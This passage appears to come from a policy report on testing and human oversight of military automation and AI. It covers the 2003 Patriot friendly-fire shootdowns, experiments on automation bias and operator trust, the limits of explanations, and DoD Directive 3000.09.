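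US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a simpler explanation. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence by the crew. The British list is more useful to testers because IFF equipment will sometimes fail, and they can check what a battery does when that happens.

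Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry says about one minute, and adds that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Hawley puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities*, published on the Australian Army website The Cove, gives three minutes from classification to destruction. These figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters because a crew with a minute might have queried the track with the neighbouring battery, while a crew with ten seconds could do little except decide whether to believe the screen.

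### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before Patriot fired, so units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to locate the missile and detected an F/A-18 instead.

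The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command's summary, in which two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. They grew more confident as their reports matched, and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. In either account, the agreement between stations was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of equipment and could make the same mistake.

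An Army board later decided that the director had enough information to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that conclusion hindsight. The director either had not known or had forgotten that making a launcher ready in automatic mode amounted to an order to fire.

The Army has since added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, launchers can be ready, but an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. This is a much better safeguard than standby because crews no longer have to choose between an unready launcher and one that may fire by itself.

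### How the crews came to trust the computer

Hawley's causal model starts with what he calls undisciplined automation. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew. They paid little attention to what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train crews for them. Testers also did not establish how reliable the crew and the machine were together. Patriot's crews had moved from operating the system to supervising it over successive upgrades, so at no single point did someone have to redesign the job.

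Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, describe the crews' job as a catch-22. Designers automate a decision because the machine makes it better than a person, and then expect a person to notice when the machine is wrong.

The next step in the model is a series of operational tests, which showed that Patriot's automated logic misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the findings did not reach training, tactics or units' standing procedures. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, including more use of artificial intelligence. Hawley leaves open whether nobody told the users or they heard and did little about it. Either way, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for the misclassifications and never tested whether they could.

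Meanwhile, success against the Scuds had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question", and crews could go on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Their training did little to correct this. They practised engagements much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating drills until they could do them well. They passed their evaluations by performing these drills, so they and their commanders thought they were ready for combat. The Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

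Finally, the personnel system contributed by putting inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions. After 1991 the Army had reduced both the experience of its crews and their training. Together, these factors made automation bias likely, as laboratory studies of people supervising machines would also suggest.

The model is persuasive, but Hawley's team worked backwards from two accidents, so they could not show how much each factor contributed or whether removing one would have saved an aircraft. Hawley also had a stake in the conclusion because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But that paper also weakens the objection that the model is a product of hindsight. A senior warrant officer who had worked on the Army's investigation told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

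The British inquiry likewise found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This support isn't fully independent, because the British and American investigators shared information.

The model helps explain why the crews failed to catch the computer's errors, but it explains little about other factors in the accident, such as the Tornado's dead IFF and the battery's missing communications equipment. *Machine Failing* also argues that the trouble started earlier, in a development process that gave users little say until the design was hard to change. It cites a 1991 Patriot failure in which a Scud hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot's computer lost precision when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew this and had written a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for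 so long without restarting it. A clear warning to restart it regularly might have been enough to prevent the failure.

Hawley largely agrees about the development process, so the two explanations are compatible. The 1991 case also shows that information about a known fault could fail to reach Patriot crews in time, even when the remedy was simple.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

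The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. In the terms used for the tank recogniser, recall was 100 per cent. Precision was 82 per cent, since nine of the 11 targets engaged were enemy missiles.

Precision suffered because there were so few enemy missiles to find. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every missile. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. Under the zero-failure formula, testers would need about 61,000 faultless flights to rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. (The rate is rough, since some flights never went near a Patriot and others passed several.)

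The testers did not need 61,000 flights to find the fault. They had already seen misclassifications in ordinary operational tests, so misclassifications were presumably much more common than the shootdowns. The tests had not measured how often a misclassification would get past the crew and end in a launch.

The board identified three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already revealed this problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems also did not share information well, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operating methods, displays and software were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* similarly argues that automating the defences would have made more sense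 if Iraq had fired far more missiles.

The board recommended repairing the IFF, improving information sharing, and giving operators more oversight and control. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. In an extract from its classified report that Hawley quotes, the board called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

More operator control was the right remedy for the conditions of 2003, but the board also expected future wars to involve simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks, which would give crews more ambiguous tracks to judge and less time for each. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, accept that modern air defence is too fast and complex to do without automation. The difficulty is letting the system handle a mass missile attack without giving it the same freedom to engage returning friendly aircraft.

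### The test of upgraded software

The Army developed a software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults the war had exposed. In 2006 it tested the upgrade with a Patriot unit, along with a plan to move the decision about when to fire from the two people in the van to a coordination centre, similar to a Navy ship's operations room, at battalion headquarters. Hawley's team took part as human-factors evaluators.

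Before the test, crews completed the scheduled training events but did not reach the required standard of performance. Hawley reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links.

The crews' poor preparation also made it hard to judge the software. If a crew shoots at a friendly aircraft in a test, the display may have misled them, or they may not have learned to read it. Test planners responded by restricting and scripting events so that weak crews could complete them. Hawley borrows GAO's term "hollow test" for an event that meets a testing requirement but adds little knowledge.

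The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the software nevertheless mostly left out the human problems, and Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release with fixes to follow.

Armed Forces Journal reports that the Pentagon's director of operational testing reached the same conclusion about training after a later Patriot test. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not go as planned. By then trainees practised such incidents and learned to question the computer's classifications. But the Army had not made their training much longer, and crews still moved on before they became expert.

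### Who has to answer a test finding

Hawley's most useful observation is that the Army has stricter follow-up for equipment faults found in testing than for training faults. If testers find a fault in the equipment, Army rules require the programme manager to produce a "get well" plan before release, and the independent evaluator monitors its progress. If they find a fault in training, they can inform the command that runs the Army's schools and the commands that own the units, but none of these commands has to reply. The evaluator for the 2006 test believed it had no authority to demand a plan from them.

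Officials often dismissed Patriot's human-performance problems as training issues to fix later, and Hawley found that most were never addressed. Treating problems as training issues makes it easy for a programme to set aside unwelcome findings. The current Department of Defense instruction on operational testing leaves a similar gap.

Hawley also recommends that testers treat the crew's performance as part of the system's performance, whereas the Army classed it as a matter of support. He says testers should confirm that crews are competent before the test starts and should not rely mainly on questionnaires, because operators who are new to a system often "don't know what they don't know".

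Hawley, a human-factors specialist, is just as critical of his own profession. In assessing Patriot, human-factors specialists kept examining controls and displays as if crews still worked the system by hand, and they never mentioned the USS Vincennes, a Navy cruiser that had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### Does the Navy do better?

The Vincennes was using Aegis, a ship-based air defence system that can also fire without human input. Kahn and colleagues compare it with Patriot to show how an organisation can create or reduce automation bias. In their view, the Army organised its crews around the machine's decisions, while the Navy organised its crews around human ones. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that the IFF equipment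 might be faulty.

But the Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes disaster, which killed nearly 300 people. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. The Patriot crews had made a different error by accepting wrong information from a machine. After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy spent more than ten years researching how crews make decisions. According to Hawley and Mares, it concluded that good awareness depends on expertise, and that training must prepare whole teams for ambiguous situations.

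The claim that organisation explains the difference is hard to test with so few accidents. It also isn't clear that the Navy has a better record. In December 2024 a Navy ship shot down a US Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both aviators ejected safely, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* identifies the ship as a cruiser, and the Navy's cruisers carry Aegis. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft each system tracked and the number it nearly shot down.

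The two systems also differ in ways unrelated to culture. Kahn and colleagues describe the systems' functions as very similar, but they also report that an Aegis crew can automate separate identification tasks one at a time and limit some of them to a geographic area. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. A cruiser also has a full operations room, while the battery that shot down the Tornado was missing its communications equipment.

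The Navy's doctrine was less cautious than the comparison suggests. Under the same 1991 manual, sailors had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they had received no correct IFF response. A Tornado whose IFF was not working might have been in as much danger from a crew that followed this rule.

Organisation probably helps to explain whether crews err by relying too much on the machine or too much on their own judgement, because crews learn from it to favour one or the other. There is much less evidence that it explains how often they shoot down the wrong aircraft.

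### Known and unknown faults

Patriot's faults in 2003 were in software that followed rules written by programmers, so investigators could compare the criteria for an anti-radiation missile with the Tornado's flight path and conclude that the criteria were too broad. A tester could have done the same before the war. If a learned component had classified the Tornado, there would have been no list of criteria to read, and an investigator might never have established why the aircraft was classified as a missile.

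Better communication would therefore help less with a learned component, because testing may not reveal the fault that crews need to know about. With Patriot, the Army had a finding about misclassification that it could have passed to crews, and even one sentence in a manual might have given them a reason to hesitate.

The lesson about untested assumptions applies to both kinds of software. If a safety case relies on operators to catch the machine's errors, testers can plant errors and see whether operators catch them, even when the testers don't know the machine's real faults. Patriot's testers could have run such a trial before 2003 using the misclassifications they already knew about.

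Hawley's advice on trust is harder to apply. He wants crews to learn from experience when they can rely on the system and when they should look more closely. That works if errors follow a pattern people can recognise, such as occurring when aircraft descend towards the radar. If a learned component's errors follow no such pattern, even years of experience might not teach crews when to look more closely.

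## How operators judge and rely on a system they cannot fully know

Instructors can teach crews only about failures that somebody has found. If no tester ever ran a mine-hunting sonar over a seabed of broken shell, no manual will cover those conditions, and operators will have to discover the sonar's limits on the job.

### What 20 good runs can show

An operator who has watched an uncrewed vehicle complete 20 runs without a failure will probably feel that it works. If the runs are independent and the vehicle succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance of such a record is

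0.99^20 = 0.82

If the vehicle succeeds only 95 per cent of the time, the chance is

0.95^20 = 0.36

The second vehicle fails five times as often, yet more than a third of its operators would have seen no failures. An operator who has seen none, and who first thought the two success rates equally likely, should put the chance of having the better vehicle at 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.36), or about 70 per cent.

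| Faultless runs | Chance if 99% reliable | Chance if 95% reliable | Resulting belief that the vehicle is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 70% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 89% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 98% |

Under the zero-failure formula, 20 good runs exclude only failure rates above about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Bad luck misleads operators just as easily. An operator who sees exactly one failure in 20 runs should be about 70 per cent sure of having the worse vehicle, but 18 per cent of operators with the better vehicle will see at least one failure in their first 20 runs. Two crews with identical vehicles can therefore reach opposite opinions even if both reason well.

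Real encounters are less informative than this. Operators don't notice every failure, and if they notice only half, 20 apparently good runs raise their confidence that they have the better vehicle to only 60 per cent. Twenty runs on dry roads are also almost no evidence of how the vehicle will perform in mud. Thirty crews who pooled their records would have 600 runs, with about six failures if the vehicle is the better one and 30 if it is the worse, which is easily enough to tell them apart. But someone has to collect those records before an update changes the vehicle.

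People also generalise from failures in a way that may not suit machines. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which an aid made mistakes on easy targets. Participants came to trust and use it less, even though it performed perfectly on the hard ones. Losing trust in a human colleague for this reason would be reasonable, since someone who misses an obvious target will probably miss a subtle one, but the targets that are hard for a learned component may differ from those that are hard for people.

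Delayed feedback makes learning even harder, because an operator with several AI advisers may blame the wrong one for a loss that comes long after the advice. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies this kind of mistake in a game where one AI advises on defence and another on offence.

### When the operator and the aid disagree

A decision aid forces the operator to act on such thin evidence every time the two disagree. In the simplest case there are two possible answers, such as friend or enemy, and the operator and the aid make independent errors. If the operator is right with probability h and the aid with probability a, then when they disagree the aid is right with probability

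a(1 - h) / [a(1 - h) + h(1 - a)]

This is more than one half whenever a is greater than h. An operator who is right 72 per cent of the time should defer to an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, because the aid will be right in 78 per cent of their disagreements. If the aid is right only half the time, it will be right in 28 per cent of them, and the operator should ignore it. To apply this rule, the operator needs to know the aid's accuracy in the conditions at hand, which incomplete testing may not have established.

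*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) put people in roughly this position. Participants watched a quick series of eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark and had to say which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

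In a laboratory experiment with 135 university participants, people reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. Among 423 online participants, the reversal rate was 67 per cent and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the robot's agreement was no evidence that they were right.

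Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which fairly describes the outcome, but the participants may not have been foolish. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they had no way to learn that it was guessing, and many were unsure of their own answers. The study shows how easily a confident adviser of unknown accuracy can make people worse at a task they could otherwise do. The task was deliberately unlike real military targeting, and the results do not show how a trained drone crew would behave.

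### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

The largest experiment on this question in a military setting used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each person did five practice rounds, then ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds each. In most of the ten rounds, they received advice after answering, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

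People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is plausible, but switching is not the same as automation bias, because an aid is meant to help people switch to the right answer. The average respondent also got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many respondents had little to lose by taking advice.

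The researchers also varied what they told people about testing. They told some that the adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, and told others that its testing was still under way. The first description raised switching after AI advice by about 1.7 percentage points. This effect was small, but the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. People who already trusted AI responded to it much more than people who did not.

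Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the researchers estimate from a statistical model that cadets followed the AI's advice in 8 per cent of the trials where it was wrong, against 18 per cent for the public. As a share of all trials, about half of which contained wrong advice, the rates were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent.

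This is encouraging, but it is hard to know what caused it. The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the public. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets are also students, with no experience of relying on a particular machine for months.

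The officers responded more strongly than the public to the description of testing, switching 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. That might be true in service if the testing covered the situation the operator faced. But in the experiment the description did not predict accuracy, so the result could equally mean that officers will rely on the words "extensively tested" without knowing what the tests left out.

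The study's figure for under-reliance is much less convincing. It reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44 per cent of trials and the public in 45 per cent. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, about 44 per cent of them with AI advice, which gives roughly 520 rounds, and the analysis covers 516. The advice should have been right in about 258 of these, and the study counts 229 as rejections. For that count to be correct, cadets must have started with the wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten rounds with right advice, which is very unlikely given that they scored 77 per cent in practice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet had no reason to switch because the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

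### Trained personnel who over-rely and under-rely

Smith and colleagues provide better evidence on under-reliance, and it comes from people who do the job. They analysed data from 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to search sonar images for threats on the seabed. Software circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. The software made mistakes at rates similar to those of fielded systems, but the researchers keep the rates secret.

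When rested, the operators accepted 27 per cent of the wrong cues and rejected 22 per cent of the right ones. On the two-by-two measure of reliance, they could clearly tell right cues from wrong ones, but they made both kinds of error in the same session. Simply telling them to trust the software more would probably lead them to reject fewer right cues but accept more wrong ones.

The cues did not help operators find more targets. Operators found 79.4 per cent with cues and 78.7 per cent without. The scoring was slightly harsher with cues, because an operator who marked a target correctly but rejected the circle around it got no credit. The experiment may therefore have hidden a small benefit. Even so, a navy that bought this software would not get a large improvement.

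The operators stayed awake for more than 24 hours and repeated the task during the night and the next morning. They still found about the same share of targets, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The match between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their trust in the software also declined, although the software had not changed. It is unclear whether the cues kept performance steady, because nobody searched without them while tired.

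False alarms are a common cause of under-reliance. Smith and colleagues cite a simulated drone task in which people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts when many were false. This makes a cautious setting less safe than it looks. If engineers tune a mine detector to circle anything suspicious, assuming that a false alarm only wastes time, operators may start to ignore the circles. In a luggage-screening study, however, people did better when the false alarms fell on objects that looked nothing like a threat, perhaps because such errors are easy to dismiss.

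Some people rate advice lower because it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students in computer science assessed recommendations about cyber threats and tended to disagree more with those that came from an AI. Knowing about machine learning made no difference, but students who knew more about security agreed with the advice more often. The participants were again students, but the result fits the idea that expertise in the task helps people recognise good advice. Such expertise is not enough under stress, since the crew of the USS Vincennes had it and still rejected what Aegis correctly showed them.

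### Watching a machine that seldom fails

In all these experiments, people had to respond to each piece of advice, but a supervisor of an autonomous vehicle may have nothing to respond to for hours and has to notice a failure without being prompted.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on how well people monitor an automatic system. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for engine and other malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some people and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the system had missed.

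When watching the system was their only task, people caught its failures very efficiently, whatever its reliability. People with other work missed failures because they shifted their attention away from a machine that behaved consistently, not simply because they were bored. This matters when a force decides how many jobs to give its supervisors. It also limits what the cadet study can show, because the cadets identified one aircraft at a time and had no competing tasks.

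*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) came closer to real conditions by including an experiment in which the system failed only once in three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's monitoring, and their monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse with experience. People who reported more trust also monitored less well. Trust may have caused the poor monitoring, but the reverse is also possible, since people who overlook a system's failures have less reason to distrust it.

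Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Near-Perfect Automation* that few researchers test automation that is nearly perfect. One reason is probably that such studies need many participants. If each participant sees one failure, and 40 per cent of one group would catch it compared with 60 per cent of the other, researchers need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Trained crews are rarely available in such numbers, so most of the evidence about highly reliable machines comes from people who are not trained crew members.

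It can be sensible for operators to give a reliable machine less attention. *Automation to autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025) reports that participants' trust rose with the behaviour they saw, while they gave the system less attention. It concludes that repeated exposure can help people match their trust to what a system can do. An operator who constantly watched a machine that failed once in 10,000 runs would neglect more urgent work. But the operator has to be right about the failure rate, and a month without failures is weak evidence that the rate is that low.

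How much training can help is in dispute. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. The cadet results don't quite contradict this. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but they still followed it, and they weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so their training may not explain the difference. Training may well reduce the errors without removing them, but it can't teach operators the signs of a failure that testers never saw.

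### Endsley's automation conundrum

Mica Endsley, who devised the method of freezing a simulation to question operators, describes an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). She argues that the more autonomy engineers add to a system, and the more reliable and robust it becomes, the less its operators know about the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over when needed. Her slides *situation awareness and the future of automation* give several causes: people are poor at staying vigilant, they trust the machine, the machine changes or removes information they used to receive, and they take in less when they watch than when they act.

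A more reliable machine can be safer even if its operator is less attentive and catches a smaller share of its failures. In an invented example, machine A fails in 5 per cent of missions and its alert operator catches 80 per cent of the failures, so 1 per cent of missions end badly. Machine B fails in 1 per cent of missions and its less attentive operator catches only 30 per cent of the failures, so 0.7 per cent of missions end badly.

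Then an enemy introduces a decoy that makes both machines fail in 20 per cent of missions. If the operators keep their habits, 4 per cent of A's missions and 14 per cent of B's now end badly. B's operator would probably become more careful after a few failures, but those failures could be fatal. The conundrum is therefore most dangerous when the tested failure rate stops applying, and incomplete testing makes it harder to foresee when that will happen.

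A related idea is the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people perform worse when the automation fails. A meta-analysis of 18 studies supported the idea, though its defenders concede that the analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for a trade-off from increasing the degree of automation (DOA) among expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, and did not find it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues agreed that the experiment found no DOA effect, but argued that it had not properly tested the claim about automation failures. The debate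 has continued, partly over what counts as an automation failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning's result is a good reason not to treat the conundrum as a law. Experts with well-designed displays may still understand what a highly automated plant is doing. But failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. Nuclear operators also have advantages that many military supervisors lack. They understand the physics of the plant, so they can spot an impossible pressure reading whatever the automation is doing. The supervisor of a learned target recogniser may have only its label and a blurred image. On the present evidence, the conundrum is a real tendency that expertise and design can reduce, but nobody has shown by how much for autonomous weapons.

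### Explanations can persuade without being accurate

If operators can't learn a machine's limits from tests or a few encounters, the machine could perhaps explain each decision as it makes it. An image-recognition system might outline the part of the image that led it to label an object a tank, and the operator could reject the label if the outline surrounded a bush.

An explanation helps an operator when it is true and quick to check. Patriot's classification software followed written rules, so a display could have listed the criteria that a track had met. An operator who read "descending, fast, no IFF reply" might have realised that a damaged friendly aircraft would also meet those criteria. For a learned component, engineers usually generate the explanation with a separate method that approximates what the model did. An image recogniser's explanation might outline a gun barrel when the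 camera angle had determined the answer. An operator would find the barrel convincing and become more confident in a label that was right only by luck.

Testers can check for this by painting the barrel out of the image. If the recogniser still labels the image a tank with the same confidence, the barrel was not the reason, or at least not the only one. They can then test whether the explanations help crews by giving some crews the real ones and others explanations taken from different images. If both groups accept the same share of correct labels and the same share of incorrect ones, the explanations are persuading crews without helping them tell right labels from wrong ones.

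There is some evidence that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that this can happen when explanations are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. They report that the best designs make people engage critically with an answer and verify it independently. In the drone experiment, robots that talked about the participants' choices changed slightly more minds (68 or 69 per cent) than one that displayed its verdict in a text box (65 per cent), although the talk contained no information about accuracy.

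Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation. They cite Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced overtrust in an aid for planning healthy meals by prompting people to think analytically. The idea is reasonable, but participants in the drone experiment had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still deferred to it. Deliberation probably helps more when people have something to check the advice against, and a Patriot crew with ten seconds might not have time to deliberate.

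Operators can read a display of the machine's confidence more quickly than an explanation. An aid might mark 80 of every 100 labels "high confidence" and 20 "low". If 95 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second are right in tested conditions, there will be four errors in the first group and eight in the second. An operator who has time to recheck only the 20 low-confidence labels, and corrects every mistake in them, will catch eight of the 12 errors.

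In fog, where nobody has tested the aid, it might mark the same number of labels "high confidence" while only 60 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the rest are right. The same careful operator would then catch only 12 of the 44 errors, and the display would look exactly as it did before. Testers would have to check the confidence markings in fog before crews could rely on them there, and again whenever engineers retrained the model.

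## Keeping human control when testing is incomplete

An armed force that can't fully test an AI system may ask a person to approve the system's decisions. This helps only if that person can recognise a bad decision and stop it, and incomplete testing makes bad decisions harder to recognise.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that does not come from the machine, time to consider it, the authority and means to stop the action, and enough skill to tell good outputs from bad. A review can fail if any one of these is missing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but could not see the wider air picture. The captain whose boat capsized in California had no way to take control of the drone boat under tow. Authority can also be merely formal, as when an officer may reject any target but knows that the commander is counting strikes.

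In an invented example, an AI system recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors misses 20, and one who catches 20 per cent misses 40. Either reviewer may also reject correct recommendations.

| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 20 | 40 |
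| Sound recommendations rejected | 95 of 950 (10%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| Total approved | 875 | 971 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 2.3% | 4.1% |

Without review, 5 per cent of the targets would be wrong, so the hurried reviewer achieves little. The careful reviewer does much better, and not just by rejecting more recommendations, since someone who rejected 125 at random would catch only about six errors.

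A commander might still prefer the hurried reviewer, because three-quarters of the careful reviewer's rejections were mistakes, and those mistakes are the easiest part of the record to criticise if nobody investigates the approved targets. The careful review prevents 30 wrong attacks but also blocks or delays 95 sound ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong attack is more than about three times as bad as a missed or delayed sound one. A wrong strike on a building that may contain families surely meets that threshold.

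To make this calculation, the commander needs to know how many recommendations are wrong and how many of those the reviewer catches. A test programme should provide both numbers for the conditions in which the force is fighting.

### Directive 3000.09

The main U.S. rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They cover autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which engage only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

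All these weapons must go through verification, validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing, whichever route the department uses to buy them and whether or not the operational test office oversees them. The requirement therefore formally covers weapons bought through the middle-tier route, but someone still has to check that the testing happened.

Testers must examine unanticipated behaviour and allow for an enemy who adapts. After initial operational testing, they must check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features, and they must test any new operating state separately. The directive sets no maximum failure rate. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so officials must decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

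The rules on operators are stronger than those in the department's general instruction on operational testing. The services must certify that they have trained operators in what the system can do. They must also review training and doctrine periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limitations in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The interface has to show the system's status and make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine. But the text doesn't explicitly require instructors to use the test findings, and training can't cover limitations that the tests missed.

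Designers must enable the people in charge of a weapon to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can differ between weapons and between functions of one weapon. A commander can exercise judgment without manual control by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

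The directive is often misunderstood, including inside the Pentagon. A defence official told reporters in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But no rule requires a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025), who worked on the directive's 2023 version as a Pentagon official, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Such a rule would also contradict the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon.

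Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive this for urgent military need, but must now notify Congress of a waiver. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment, not people. A system like Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify. The need to respond quickly is a good reason for the exemption, but the 2003 shootdowns happened in this kind of defence.

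### Its status in late 2026, and the British position

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the department until 3 September to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for modest changes to the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. By law the department must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, but the notice need not be public.

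Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Hegseth's January AI memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. This seems wrong, or at least premature, because the Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement in late March.

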